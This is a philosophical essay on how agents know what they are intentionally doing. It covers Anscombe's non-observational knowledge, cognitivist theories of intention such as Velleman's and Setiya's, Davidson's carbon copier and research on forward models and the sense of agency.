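Most skilled action would be impossible without perception. A driver watches the road, and a painter watches the edge of her brush. Anscombe agreed that people use their senses throughout an action, and held that the agent then has two kinds of knowledge. One is the account she could give, without appealing to observation, of what she is doing. The other is speculative knowledge of exactly what is happening to the material she is working on.

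Her defence depends on distinguishing perception as a means of acting, which helps someone do a thing, from perception as evidence that she is doing it. The woman at the blackboard could use her eyes to keep her lines straight and stay on the board, but she doesn't have to read the words to know which words they are. Kevin Falvey compares this with doing a mathematical proof on paper. A mathematician has to see what she has written in order to continue, but "I see a line of symbols here" is not a premise of her proof.

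The distinction is sound, and it answers the objection for many actions. One way to apply it is to imagine taking the perception away. If the lights go out while the painter is working, she can no longer see to paint neatly, but she still knows that she is painting the wall. Another way is to ask how she knows what she is doing. "Because I can see that I am" would be an odd answer if the question were about painting the wall. It would be a natural one if she had heard that the shop had been mixing up its colours and someone asked whether she was painting the wall yellow.

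In Schwenkler's best example against Anscombe, perception serves as both a guide to action and evidence. The man at the pump has heard that the pipe often breaks, and he has a device that shows how much poison is in the cistern. As he pumps, he sees the level rising. He uses the reading as a guide, because he would try something else if the level stopped rising. He also uses it as evidence that he is poisoning the water supply. He would point to the device if someone asked how he knew, and without it he would not know. The distinction between a means and evidence still applies, but it doesn't help Anscombe, because the same reading is both.

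A possible reply draws on Thompson's view that an agent learns by perception how much he has done but knows independently what he is doing, like someone who checks each carbon copy and redoes the faint ones. This fits a man who looks only at the end of the morning to see whether he has put in enough poison, but not one who wants to find out whether the pipe is broken now. If the level never changed, the second man would learn that he is not poisoning the water at all.

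Anscombe could say instead that what the man learns from the device is not the special knowledge that people have of their intentional actions. But then he is doing something intentionally that he knows about only through observation, which her argument was supposed to exclude. She had said that the question "Why?" does not apply to someone who knows what he is doing only because he has noticed it. Yet it does apply to the man with the device, who can explain exactly why he is poisoning the water. It does not apply to the pedestrian who notices that she is setting off the traffic lights, but the reason is that she was not trying to set them off, and how she found out makes no difference.

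Schwenkler takes the example to show that practical knowledge can rest on perception, and thinks Anscombe missed this because she modelled human agents too closely on God. As Aquinas conceived him, God creates the whole of a thing and can know it completely by knowing his own plan, whereas people can only rearrange existing materials, which may not behave as they expect.

He would still call the man's knowledge "non-observational" in a sense he takes from Brian O'Shaughnessy. In this sense, an observer watches something take its own course, whereas an agent looks at what he is doing in order to control it. The contrast is useful, but using Anscombe's word this way gives up her claim that the agent's knowledge does not depend on perceiving the action.

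Anscombe's claim is still true of much of what people do. Falvey, who defends a version of it, concedes that someone in a difficult or unfamiliar situation may need observation to support what he says he is doing. Schwenkler accepts that an agent who knows enough about her circumstances may know that she is doing something just by choosing to do it. A woman pushing up a sash that has always moved freely can know that she is opening the window without looking or paying attention to how it feels. If she knows that the sash often sticks, she has to see or feel it move to know that she is opening the window.

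## Whether to intend something is to believe one will do it

Cognitivism about intention is the view that intending to do something is, or includes, believing that one will do it. This could explain why a woman opening a window that has always moved freely seems to know that she is opening it just because she decided to. If cognitivism is right, her decision gives her the belief that she will open the window, and since the decision also leads her to open it, the belief is usually true.

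The way people talk gives this view some support. The philosopher H. P. Grice pointed out in 1971 that it is odd to say "I intend to do it, but I might not do it." People also usually express an intention by saying "I am going to", as they would a belief about the future. But Davidson thought such evidence might have another explanation. Someone who announces an intention normally implies that his hearers can count on him, so it would be odd to add "but I might not" even if his intention included no belief. And the forgetful driver who intends to get gas on her way home can naturally say that she might forget.

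### Four versions of cognitivism

Grice held that nobody intends to do something without believing that he will do it, but he denied that a decision could supply the belief. He thought that if people could form beliefs about their own future by deciding, without enough evidence, deciding would be "a case of licensed wishful thinking". He therefore distinguished willing, which involves no belief, from inferring that one will act. A man who intends to swim wills to swim, knows that he wills this, and infers from what he knows of his abilities that he will swim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that, on accounts of this kind, the belief only registers what the man is doing and does not help cause him to swim.

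Gilbert Harman gave belief a larger role in intention. In 1976 he described intentions as conclusions of practical reasoning, so that a woman who wants fresh air might conclude "I will open the window" and thereby intend to open it. But people sometimes intend to act on the spur of the moment, for no particular reason. Harman later described intentions by their effects instead, as beliefs about what one is doing or will do that can guide and motivate action.

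In *Practical Reflection* (1989), David Velleman tried to explain how a belief could motivate anyone. He defined an intention as an expectation that makes itself come true, that a person has because she wants it to come true, and that represents itself as being of this kind. On his account, people want to know what they are doing, and they can ensure that they know by doing what they already expect to do. In *Replies to Discussion on The Possibility of Practical Reason*, he explains that an agent primarily wants to know what he is doing now, and achieves this mainly by knowing what he is about to do. So once the woman expects to open the window, she has a further motive for opening it, because otherwise she would not know what she was doing.

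In his lecture notes *Velleman on Intention*, Holton (2009) uses an insomniac to explain why Velleman's definition of intention mentions desire. The man believes he will stay awake, this belief keeps him awake, and he realises that it does. His expectation is self-fulfilling, but he doesn't intend to stay awake. If he believed it because he wanted to stay awake, it would be much more plausible that he intended to.

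Velleman holds that the desire for self-knowledge gives people a general motive to do what they expect to do. Bratman objected that this motive would apply too widely. A speaker may expect to mispronounce a word without intending to, yet on Velleman's view she should have some motive to mispronounce it. Velleman can deny that her expectation is an intention, since she doesn't want to get the word wrong, but he still has to explain why her desire for self-knowledge doesn't give her a motive to get it wrong.

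Rae Langton raises a different difficulty for the desire to know what one is doing, which Velleman attributes to agents. In her *Intention as Faith* (2004), a shopper puts butter in his basket, and someone asks whether he did so in order to know what he was doing. He would surely say no. Velleman compares the desire to the aim of not hurting oneself when moving about, which also guides people without their thinking about it. Langton replies that people would accept on reflection that they had been avoiding pain, whereas the shopper would reject the motive Velleman gives him. If Velleman is right, people are mistaken about why they act whenever they carry out an intention.

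Kieran Setiya's account does not rely on this desire. Like Harman in his later work, he takes an intention to be a belief that can motivate the action it is about. He also denies Velleman's further claim that practical reasoning is a kind of theoretical reasoning, or reasoning about what is true. That claim faces what Davidson considered the strongest argument against identifying intentions with beliefs: the traveller's love of musicals is a reason for her to go to New York, but it is not evidence that she will. In *Radical Cognitivism about Practical Reason*, Ratoff (2023) considers whether deliberation could be a special kind of theoretical calculation despite this difference.

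Other cognitivists accept the difference and give up the assumption that only evidence can make a belief rational. Marušić and Schwenkler hold in *Intending is Believing* that to intend something is "neither more nor less than" to believe, on the basis of practical reasoning, that one will do it. The traveller's love of musicals could then help make her belief rational. Clark holds in *Intentions, Intending, and Belief* that intending always comes with a belief, but that the belief is no part of the intention.

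### From consistent beliefs to consistent intentions

Cognitivism could also explain why people's intentions should be consistent with one another and with their beliefs, as Bratman held. Suppose the traveller intends to be at a theatre in New York at eight on Saturday and also intends to be at a dinner in Washington at eight. If intending includes believing, then:

1. She believes that she will be in New York at eight.
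2. She believes that she will be in Washington at eight.
3. She believes that nobody can be in both cities at once.

These beliefs cannot all be true, so the ordinary requirement to have consistent beliefs already rules out her having both intentions. It doesn't rule out her wanting both evenings, because wanting something doesn't include believing it will happen.

Means-end coherence, the requirement to intend the means one believes necessary, seems to follow in a similar way. If the traveller intends to see the musical, she believes that she will see it. She also believes that she will see it only if she buys a ticket. These beliefs entail that she will buy one, so if she neither intends nor expects to, she has missed an obvious consequence of what she believes.

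The force of this argument differs across the four versions of cognitivism. On Grice's account, the conflict is between beliefs that the traveller infers from what she wills, so the argument does not show what would be wrong with willing both evenings. On Harman's account, her intentions are themselves beliefs, so the requirement applies to them directly. Velleman can add that incompatible expectations would defeat her aim of knowing what she is doing, since at most one could come true.

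Setiya restricts the argument about means to means that the agent will take only because she intends to. This excludes the case of John Broome's traveller, who doesn't need to intend to wake at six, since a donkey will wake him then anyway. But nobody will buy the theatre ticket by accident, so the woman who intends to see the musical must believe that she will buy one because she intends to. That belief is false if she doesn't intend to buy one.

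An agent might have good reasons for falsely believing that she intends to take the means to her end. For example, she may misremember last week's deliberations and think she has already decided to buy a ticket online tonight. Her beliefs are consistent and she has drawn the right consequences from them, yet she does not intend to take the means. Bratman asked cognitivists why such an agent has to form the intention and not just the corresponding belief. Bratman's *Setiya on intention, rationality and reasons* (2009) also challenges Setiya's claim that an intention is a special kind of belief.

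Cognitivism therefore explains consistency better than it explains means-end coherence. Even consistency can also be explained in another way, because someone who commits herself to two plans for the same evening will waste a ticket or disappoint her friends, whatever she believes.

### The carbon copier

Davidson imagined a man writing on a stack of paper with carbon sheets in between, which copy what he writes on the top page onto the pages below. He presses hard because he wants to make ten legible copies, but he can't see the lower pages and doubts that he is getting through to all of them. If all ten copies turn out legible, it seems that he was making them intentionally, since that was why he pressed so hard. But he did not know or believe that he was making ten copies; he knew only that he was trying to.

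Some numbers show how reasonable his doubt can be. Suppose that each copy has a 0.9 chance of being legible, independently of the others. The chance that all ten are legible is then

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35.

He can be fairly confident about any particular sheet, and on average he will get nine good copies. But the odds are almost two to one that at least one copy will be illegible. He would need a chance of about 0.93 on each sheet to have an even chance of ten good copies, and almost 0.99 to be 90% sure of all ten.

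The assumption of independence matters because if the copies could only fail together, for instance because the pen had broken, the chance of getting all ten would be 0.9, and he might well believe that he was succeeding. But Davidson's example requires only that a person can do something intentionally when he has good reason to doubt that he is doing it, whatever the exact probability.

The probabilities also raise a problem for the cognitivist explanation of consistency. Holton mentions that philosophers disagree about whether a rational person must believe the conjunction of all her beliefs. In a large lottery, for example, she may believe of each ticket that it will lose without believing that they all will. Similarly, the copier may believe of each sheet that it will be legible, and also believe that at least one of the ten will not be. These beliefs cannot all be true, but each seems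 reasonable. The argument from consistent beliefs to consistent intentions assumed that inconsistent beliefs are always irrational, which is no longer obvious if a chance of 0.9 is enough for belief.

### Replies on behalf of cognitivism

Harman and Velleman said that agents like the copier intend only to try. The copier believes that he is trying to make ten copies, so if that is all he intends, he has the belief that cognitivism requires. But if he lifts the top sheet and finds only eight legible copies, this reply implies that he has done everything he intended to do, since he did try. Yet he would be much more likely to think that he had failed, and to write the page out again. The reply also doesn't work for the forgetful driver, who knows that if getting gas slips her mind, she won't even try to get any.

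Bratman himself said that his video game player intends only to try for each target, but that player knows he can't hit both. The copier has no such reason to intend only to try. He can settle on making ten copies, buy a harder pen for the purpose and turn down other work until he has finished, while doubting that this attempt will succeed.

Another reply is that the copier knows what he is doing under a more basic description. He believes that he is writing and pressing hard, and this is how he is making the copies. Setiya uses this idea in a weaker condition on intentional action, which Sinhababu quotes. On this condition, a person who does something intentionally must believe that he is doing it, be more confident of it than he would have been otherwise, or do it by doing other things that he believes, or is more confident, that he is doing.

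The copier knows he is pressing hard, but he also intends to make ten copies, and the reply doesn't show that this intention includes a belief that he will make them. The concession is a large one for anyone who agrees with Anscombe, because she held that an agent knows what he is doing under every description under which it is intentional.

There also isn't always a more basic description to fall back on. Setiya imagines a patient recovering from paralysis who tries to clench his fist behind his back while the hand is under anaesthetic. He can't see or feel whether it is moving, and he isn't sure that it is. If the fist does close, he clenches it intentionally, but he seems to do nothing else in order to clench it.

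This is why Setiya also includes confidence in his condition. The patient doesn't believe that he is clenching his fist, but he is more confident of it than he would be if he weren't trying. Deciding to press hard likewise makes the copier far more confident that he will get ten legible copies, even though he still thinks it unlikely. If writing lightly gave each copy an even chance of being legible, the chance of getting all ten would be about 0.001, compared with 0.35 when he presses hard.

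Partial belief seems to describe the copier correctly, but it weakens the argument that intentions must be consistent. Bratman's player, who has a 30% chance with each missile, can consistently be 21% confident of hitting the first target, 21% confident of hitting the second and certain that he won't hit both. Holton suggests that there might be partial intentions to match partial beliefs, and that only full intentions need to be consistent. But people also have to coordinate plans they aren't sure they will carry out. A traveller who isn't sure that she will catch the last train still shouldn't agree to meet someone across town when it leaves. Bratman's account of planning explains why, but her partial beliefs do not.

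A different reply draws on Michael Thompson's point about unfinished actions. "He is making ten copies" does not imply that he will have made ten when he puts down the pen. If he is going to check the sheets and go over any faint ones, he can know that he is making ten copies before he knows whether his first attempt has worked.

This is a good answer for a man who can correct his mistakes. But suppose he signs a form only once, and a clerk takes the sheets away immediately. If one of the carbons is in upside down, he isn't on the way to making ten copies, and he can't rule that out without looking. The reply is also less convincing for intentions about the future. A man who promises to deliver ten copies tomorrow has to consider whether he will finish them, and knowing that he will be making them is not enough.

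### Believing before there is evidence

The copier is a problem for cognitivism because he doubts that he is succeeding, but confident agents raise a problem too. Before a woman decides whether to open a window, she may have no more evidence that she will open it than that she will leave it shut. If her decision is a belief, she seems to form it before she gets the evidence for it. This is what Grice meant by wishful thinking, since wanting fresh air is not evidence that she will get it.

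Velleman answers that the belief can come before the evidence for it. If someone expects to open the window, and knows that in simple matters like this she does what she expects to do, her expectation is itself good evidence that she will open it. She can also see in advance that whichever belief she forms will be true and well supported. Holton, in *Free Will XV*, describes this as a position in which someone could correctly affirm either of two inconsistent statements. A diner choosing between soup and salad would be right whether she said she would have the soup or the salad.

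Langton doubts that such beliefs are a good model for intentions. She compares them with an example from William James, in which a climber can escape from a mountainside only by a terrible leap. He has never attempted anything like it, so he has no evidence that he can do it. But confidence would steady his feet, and doubt would make him fall. He believes that he will get across because he wants to, and he succeeds because he believes it. Langton calls this attitude faith. She focuses on its being wishful and self-fulfilling, as intentions are on Velleman's account, and says little about its lack of evidence.

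Holton explains her worries with the example of a card in a closed box. The card has whatever colour a person believes it has. Someone who knew this would know that if he believed the card was blue, he would be right, but it is hard to see how he could come to believe it just by choosing to. Even if he could, he would be making the card fit his belief, when a belief is supposed to fit the facts.

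The comparison with the climber is partly unfair to Velleman. A woman who has opened the same window hundreds of times has plenty of evidence that she can open it. Before deciding, she lacks only evidence about what she will choose, and she supplies that by choosing. So Velleman can explain how her belief is justified once she has it. The card is a harder case for him, because it shows that knowing a belief would be true if one held it is not enough to make one hold it. He can reply that people form such beliefs whenever they make decisions, but anyone who doubts that decisions are beliefs will not accept this explanation.

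Berislav Marušić goes further than Velleman, arguing that a person can believe that she will do something without knowing that her intention will be effective, provided she knows that doing it is up to her. A smoker might then resolve to quit, and believe that she will, even though she knows that most people who resolve to quit fail. This fits the thought that she shouldn't treat her own future conduct as merely something to predict. But her doctor, who has the same statistics, would be rash to believe that she will quit, and Marušić has to explain why her belief is not equally rash.

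### Knowing how

Setiya accepts that people normally need evidence before they form a belief, but he thinks intentions can be exempt when the agent knows how to do what she intends. The woman knows how to open a window, so she may believe without prior evidence that she will open it. James's climber doesn't know how to make his leap, so his belief is not exempt. Setiya also thinks the woman's know-how explains why she deserves credit when her belief comes true.

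Bob Beddor and Carlotta Pavese make the stronger claim that anyone who does something intentionally knows that she is doing it, and knows this in virtue of knowing how to do it (quoted in Shepherd and Carter, *Knowledge, Practical Knowledge, and Intentional Action*, 2022).

Know-how helps to explain why a skilled person's decisions are usually a good guide to what she is doing, but it does not guarantee that she will succeed. The painter whose shop mistakenly gave her green paint still knows how to paint a wall yellow. If know-how alone entitled her to believe that she was doing so, she would be entitled to believe it even with the wrong paint. A defender can accept this, since a justified belief may be false, but it means that her knowledge depends on the color of the paint as well as on her skill.

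Setiya's recovering patient is a more awkward case. In a sense he still knows how to clench his fist, but after months of paralysis he would be foolish to be sure that he was clenching it. He seems to lack evidence that his hand works. One could say instead that he has lost his know-how and will regain it when his hand recovers, but then he could regain it without having any more reason to be confident. In either case, an agent can have the skill to do something without having the right to be confident that she is doing it.

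Some philosophers also deny that intentional action requires know-how. Kirley (2022) argues against this requirement in *Intentional Action, Know-how, and Lucky Success*, and holds that its failure limits what practical knowledge can be. If people can do things intentionally without knowing how to do them, know-how cannot explain all the knowledge they have of their intentional actions.

### Inferring the action from the intention

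Sarah Paul (2009), in *How We Know What We're Doing*, agrees that people can usually say what they are doing without watching themselves, but denies that this is a reason to count intentions as beliefs. On her view, an intention is a distinctively practical attitude, and having one does not require believing that one will succeed. People know what they are doing because they infer it from what they intend and from what else they believe. The woman's reasoning, if she spelled it out, might be:

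1. I intend to open the window now.
2. When I intend to do something like this, in circumstances like these, I normally do it.
3. Nothing seems to be stopping me.
4. So I am opening the window.

She can know that the first premise is true without looking at the window, since people can know their own intentions without watching what they do. The other premises come from experience. She doesn't have to go through the steps consciously, just as someone who hears keys in the door doesn't have to reason aloud that her husband is home.

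Grice also thought that people infer that they will do something from their willing to do it. But he held that someone who does not draw this conclusion does not fully intend the action, and Paul does not require this. Her account therefore deals easily with the copier. He knows that he intends to make ten copies, and he believes that attempts like this one succeed about 35% of the time. He concludes that he is trying and may well not be succeeding, which is what Davidson said he knew. The recovering patient can reason in the same way. Paul's account also allows that someone driving home while thinking about something else may change gear intentionally without drawing any conclusion about it.

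Paul also avoids the objection about missing evidence. The woman's decision is not a belief, so it doesn't need evidence. Her belief that she is opening the window does need evidence, and she has it, because she already has the intention and knows how reliable such intentions are.

Alex Byrne points out that even people with a poor record of doing what they intend don't hesitate once they have decided, which is some evidence against such an inference. But these people may be overconfident, as people often are about their plans, and the forgetful driver does take her record into account.

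A more basic objection is that other people can make the same inference. If the woman tells her husband in the next room that she intends to open the window now, he can use the same premises to conclude that she is opening it. She knows the first premise in a special way, but after that she has no advantage over him. On this account, she has special knowledge of her intention but not of her action, which is close to the division Anscombe rejected.

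Whether Paul's agent knows her action "without observation" depends on how strictly one takes the phrase. Xu (2016), in *Is the Knowledge a Man Has of What He Is Intentionally Doing*, discusses Adrian Haddock's definition, on which knowledge is observational if the knower needs a reason, acquired by perception, that shows or suggests that the thing is so. The agent doesn't need to perceive the window now, but she relies on what she learned from perceiving windows before. Anscombe used the phrase to exclude inference as well as perception, so by her standard Paul has given up the idea that we know our actions without observation, and kept it at most for our intentions.

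Paul also gives up Anscombe's claim that knowledge is necessary for intentional action, which the copier example already makes hard to defend. The greater loss is Anscombe's idea that the agent's knowledge is "the cause of what it understands". For Paul, the woman's intention causes her to open the window, and her belief that she is opening it is a conclusion she draws from that intention. She could open the window just as well without drawing that conclusion.

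Cognitivists can keep more of this idea, because on most of their accounts the belief itself moves the agent to act. But they then have to explain the copier's doubts and the missing evidence. Campbell, in *An Epistemology for Practical Knowledge*, tries to keep Anscombe's idea without these difficulties by suggesting that practical knowledge involves intention in the way that speculative knowledge involves belief. The woman's knowledge that she is opening the window would then not have to include a belief. This preserves Anscombe's contrast between two kinds of knowledge, but it requires giving up the standard view that whoever knows something also believes it.

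## How the motor system predicts movement, and what people notice

Cognitivists and Paul agree that a woman can believe she is opening a window without watching herself do it, though they disagree about whether she infers this. Research on motor control suggests another way she could know part of what she is doing. Before she can feel her arm push the sash, her brain predicts how the arm will move. If she is aware of what it predicts, she could know that her arm is moving without perceiving the movement.

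### From command to correction

Prediction is useful because feedback from the body is slow. Carota, Desmurget and Sirigu (2010), in *Forward Modeling Mediates Motor Awareness*, put the delay at about 70 milliseconds. A hand moving at 50 cm per second travels 3.5 cm in that time, so a woman reaching for a mug using feedback alone would always be correcting her movement based on where her hand had been.

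Blakemore, Wolpert and Frith (2002), in *Abnormalities in the awareness of action*, describe how the motor system could get round the delay. In outline:

1. The woman's goal is to have her hand on the mug. An inverse model, a mechanism that works back from a desired result to a command, computes a command that should get it there.
2. Her motor system sends the command to her muscles and a copy of it to a forward model.
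3. The forward model predicts where her hand will be and what she will see and feel.
4. Her motor system compares the prediction with the goal, and can adjust the command before any feedback arrives.
5. When the feedback arrives, her motor system compares it with what the forward model had predicted. It uses the difference, or error, to correct its estimate of where her hand is, and then corrects the movement.

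Researchers call this the comparator account. *Neurocomputational Mechanisms of Sense of Agency*, a review from 2025, states the prediction, the error and the correction as equations. In simplified notation:

Prediction: p(t+1) = A x̂(t) + B u(t)

Error: e(t+1) = y(t+1) − H p(t+1)

Correction: x̂(t+1) = p(t+1) + K e(t+1)

Here x̂ is the estimated state of the hand (such as its position and velocity), p is the predicted state, u is the command and y is the feedback. A describes how the hand would keep moving without a new command, B describes what the command adds, and H converts a state of the hand into the feedback it should produce. K, the gain, determines how much the error changes the estimate. In the simplest case, the best K is the variance of the prediction divided by the sum of the variances of the prediction and the feedback, so noisier feedback changes the estimate less.

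Suppose someone knocks the woman's arm 2 cm to the right as she reaches straight ahead. Consider only the sideways position of her hand in centimetres, set A, B and H to 1, ignore the delay, and let K be 0.6. She has sent no sideways command, so the prediction is 0. The feedback is 2, so the error is 2 and the new estimate is 0 + 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. Her motor system then commands a movement of 1.2 cm to the left and predicts that her hand will be back at 0, but it is at 0.8. The next error is therefore 0.8 and the next estimate is 0.48. A second correction leaves her hand 0.32 cm off course. With K at 1, the first correction would have been exact, but any noise in the feedback would also have moved her hand.

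Wolpert, Ghahramani and Jordan tested whether the brain works like this in *Forward dynamic models in human motor control*. Eight people each made 300 arm movements in the dark. They moved one hand along a line until a tone sounded, then used the other hand to place a cursor where they thought the first hand's thumb was. In some trials a motor pushed lightly with or against the movement. People overestimated how far they had moved. The error rose to 0.9 cm in movements lasting about a second, then gradually declined in longer ones.

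A simulation that combined a forward model with sensory correction reproduced this rise and fall, while simulations that used only commands or only feedback did not. The researchers had set the forward model to overestimate the effect of force, so only the rise and fall of the overestimate, not its presence, is evidence for their theory. The subjects were reporting where they thought their thumbs were, so the experiment also suggests that a forward model influences what people believe about their bodies.

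### Drawing with a hidden hand

Fourneret and Jeannerod (1998), in *Limited Conscious Monitoring of Motor-Performance in Normal Subjects*, asked people to draw lines straight ahead on a tablet. A mirror hid each person's hand and showed a line from a computer screen. In some trials the computer turned the line 2, 5, 7 or 10 degrees to the left or right, and people moved their hands the other way to keep the line they saw straight. On a line 20 cm long, a turn of 10 degrees would put the hand about 3.5 cm to one side.

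After each trial, people said which way they thought their hand had moved, and they greatly underestimated how far it had gone to the side. Nine got the direction wrong and four got it right. In a second session, they answered by drawing a line with their eyes closed, and their answers were again poor.

Carota and colleagues review several similar results. In one, 13 people tracked a moving target with a joystick, and none of them noticed that the distance they had to move the joystick to get the same movement on the screen varied between sessions, from 6 to 12, 18 or 24 cm. People do notice a disturbance when it makes them miss. If a machine suddenly starts pushing someone's arm off course, he misses his target and becomes aware of the force, but if the force builds up gradually, he can keep correcting for it and doesn't notice. Carota and colleagues conclude that people are mainly aware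 of what they intend, and that they notice little about how they move as long as they succeed.

Sight could also explain the mirror experiment. The subjects intended to draw a straight line, but they also saw one, so their mistake may have come from observation. *Altered visual feedback from an embodied avatar unconsciously influences movement amplitude* supports this explanation. People moved an arm while watching a virtual arm whose movements the researchers had altered, and only 3 of 27 suspected anything. The researchers concluded that vision had overridden feeling.

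We can separate sight from intention only if people see something they do not intend. In *Body ownership increases the interference between observed and executed movements*, people tried to draw straight lines while a virtual body drew ellipses. Their hands began to trace ellipses, but afterwards they said they had drawn lines, as instructed, so their reports matched what they intended rather than what they saw. This is only modest support for the role of intention, because the researchers gathered these remarks informally, and the same people said that during the task it had felt as though they were drawing ellipses.

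The mirror experiment also raises a problem for the idea that people are aware of their forward models' predictions. To keep the line straight, each subject's brain had to send commands that moved the hand sideways. A forward model that received a copy of those commands should have predicted a sideways movement, and a subject who was aware of that prediction should have known about the movement. The forward model might have learned to predict the line in the mirror instead, but that would have been hard when the angle kept changing. A simpler explanation is that the subjects were aware of their goal.

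### Stimulating the brain during surgery

Desmurget, Reilly and colleagues (2009), in *Movement Intention After Parietal Cortex Stimulation in Humans*, studied seven patients who were awake during brain surgery. Stimulating the right parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain, made patients want to move their left hand, arm or foot. Stimulating the left parietal cortex made them want to move their lips and talk. With a stronger current, patients believed they had moved, although recordings showed no activity in their muscles. Yong (2009), in *Electrical stimulation produces feelings of free will*, reports that one man wanted to lick his lips after a weak current and said after a stronger one, "I moved my mouth. I talked. What did I say?"

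Stimulating the premotor cortex, which lies further forward in the brain, had the opposite effect. Patients moved their mouths and limbs but firmly denied having moved. One man bent his wrist, fingers and elbow and rotated his forearm, but said no when the surgeons asked whether he had felt anything.

According to Discover's *found a part of the brain that makes you want to move*, Desmurget suggested that the stronger current reached areas that simulate how a movement should unfold, which would explain why patients felt they had moved when they had not. Their belief did not come from observation, because there was no movement to observe, but it was false. Even if an arm had happened to move at that moment, a belief produced by an electrode would hardly have counted as knowledge of the movement.

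Carota and colleagues describe a study of people with parietal damage, which supports the same conclusion. Participants pressed a button whenever they liked and used a rotating spot to report when they had first felt the wish to press it. On average, healthy people reported feeling the wish 239 milliseconds before the press, and patients with parietal damage only about 50 milliseconds before. Muscles can become active 110 to 120 milliseconds before a button goes down, so the patients probably became aware of moving only after they had started, when feedback began to arrive. If so, the healthy brain has an earlier source of awareness that these patients had lost.

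The surgical findings come from very few people, all with brain tumours. In *Illusory Sensation of Movement Induced by Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation*, researchers stimulated the parietal cortex magnetically from outside the skull and produced no sensation of movement. However, they mostly targeted a different spot from Desmurget's team and used half-second bursts instead of four-second ones.

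The premotor result has better support. In *Direct electrical stimulation of the premotor cortex shuts down awareness*, patients performed a hand movement during surgery while reporting how it was going. Stimulating either the premotor cortex or an area that processes touch made the hand stop. Patients noticed that they had stopped when the touch area was stimulated, but not when the premotor cortex was. The premotor cortex therefore seems to help people tell whether they are really moving.

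### People who cannot feel their limbs

A few people have lost almost all sense of touch and body position but can still move. Researchers have studied two of them, known as IW and GL, for decades. According to *Proprioceptive loss and the perception, control and learning of arm movements*, IW lost these senses from the collar down after a viral infection at 19, and GL lost them from the mouth down. Both still feel pain and temperature, and the nerves that carry commands to their muscles are intact.

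Carota and colleagues describe an experiment in which GL bent her index finger at her own pace. Her brain showed no sign of the sensory response that such movements produced in other people, and she didn't feel the movement, yet she knew that she was moving. She couldn't tell whether the movement was going as it should. In another experiment, she pressed with one hand and matched the force fairly accurately with the other, and she was aware of how hard she was pressing.

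GL's awareness didn't depend on feeling her finger move, so it may have come from a copy of the command, as Carota and colleagues suggest. But Paul's account fits the first experiment too. GL knew that she intended to bend her finger, and she had learned from experience that it usually bends when she intends it to. The second experiment is harder to explain this way, because an intention to match a force doesn't specify how strong the force is.

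IW's case doesn't fit easily with a copy of the command either. *Control of wrist movement in deafferented man* reports that he seems to have no awareness of his hand's position or movement when he can't see it and it touches nothing. A copy of the command should have given him some awareness. The researchers may have meant only that he has no feeling of movement, in which case he and GL are alike.

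IW has lost the awareness of limb position that Anscombe used to introduce knowledge without observation, but he can still act intentionally, with great effort. *Motor output variability, deafferentation, and putative deficits in kinesthetic reafference* describes how he watches his limbs, imagines where they should be and plans every movement, even sitting. A head cold can force him to go to bed, because he cannot move without concentrating on the movement. So intentional action does not require feeling one's limbs, but most people could not act as easily as they do without it.

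Carota and colleagues imagine a device that secretly blocks someone's arm just as he starts to move it. For about 70 milliseconds he would be aware of a movement that wasn't taking place, until feedback corrected him. If a clamp held GL's finger and she couldn't see it, nothing would correct her. Something like this happens to some people who are paralysed on one side by a stroke but insist they can still move that side. The neurologist V. S. Ramachandran asked one such patient to clap. The patient moved only the right hand, as if against the left, and said, "Yes, I am clapping."

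Carota and colleagues explain such cases by damage to the mechanism that compares predicted and actual feedback. Loss of feeling seems to contribute as well. *Proprioception as a sensory root for body and motor awareness* (2025) found that patients with right-sided brain damage who were unaware of their paralysis tended to have a poorer sense of limb position. Either way, the patient's belief about clapping probably came from the intention or the command. In a healthy body, a belief with this source is usually true, partly because feedback would have corrected a failure, even if the person never attends to the feedback.

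### The sense of agency

Psychologists use the phrase "sense of agency" for a person's impression of controlling her own actions and, through them, events around her. On the comparator account, she has this impression when the feedback matches the prediction. A woman using a cursor feels that she is moving it when it follows her hand, and feels this less when it lags or wanders off. *Working Memory as a Candidate Mechanism*, a 2026 review, reports that such delays and distortions consistently weaken the sense of agency.

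The account may also explain why people find it hard to tickle themselves. If the forward model predicts a touch, the brain can cancel some of the sensation. In an experiment that Blakemore and colleagues describe, people used their left hand to move one robot arm, which made another stroke their right palm with foam. The longer the researchers delayed the stroke, up to 300 milliseconds, the more it tickled, although nobody noticed the delays. According to the 2026 review, researchers have begun to re-examine explanations of why self-produced touches feel weaker.

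People can know what their bodies are doing without having a sense of agency. Blakemore and colleagues quote a patient with schizophrenia who said, "My fingers pick up the pen, but I don't control them." In most such cases the patient intended the movement. Blakemore and colleagues suggest that these patients are aware of the intention and the movement but not of the prediction, so the movement seems to start without them. By contrast, when an "anarchic hand" picks things up against a person's will, she knows that she did not intend it. The schizophrenia cases are more puzzling for philosophers because the patients seem to be acting intentionally while denying that the action is theirs.

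Results from recent studies conflict on whether prediction matters as much as the comparator account implies. Suppose a man presses a light switch that he believes is broken. He wants the light to come on but predicts that it won't. If it does come on, the result matches his goal but contradicts his prediction. *Goals rather than predictions determine the sense of agency*, published in 2025, concludes that the sense of agency depends on the match with the goal. This conclusion agrees with the simpler explanation of the mirror experiment.

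Some critics make a conceptual objection to the comparator account. They say a prediction can't serve as a goal, because a prediction should fit what happens, whereas what happens should fit a goal. *An integral forward model of agency experience in thought and action*, also from 2025, replies by appealing to predictive processing, a theory on which the brain reduces the mismatch between prediction and result partly by acting. On this theory, a prediction can guide an action towards its own fulfilment, much as Velleman thought an expectation could. The article claims only that such an account is possible, and offers no new evidence that the brain works this way.

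*Comparing Metacognitive Representations of Bodily and External Agency* (2026) reports how well people's confidence matched the accuracy of their judgements about controlling their movements and about controlling the results of those movements. On average the match was equally good for both, but people who did well with one did not tend to do well with the other. The researchers note that others have questioned whether copies of motor commands produce predictions about anything beyond the body. In Anscombe's example of the man at the pump, a forward model may help him know that his arm is going up and down, but nobody has shown that he could learn from it that water is reaching the house.

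### Whether a forward model's prediction is the agent's knowledge

A philosopher may object that a forward model belongs to a part of the nervous system, whereas Anscombe was describing what a person knows. A woman's motor system predicts how a mug will pull on each finger, but she couldn't say what it predicts and doesn't use the prediction in her reasoning. On this view, research on forward models explains how she keeps hold of the mug but not how she knows what she is doing.

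Philosophers usually answer such an objection by comparing the case with vision. A woman can see how far away a mug is because her visual system compares the images from her two eyes, even though she knows nothing about this comparison. In the same way, a forward model could make her aware that her arm is moving without her knowing anything about motor commands. She could then say that it is moving and take this into account in deciding what to do.

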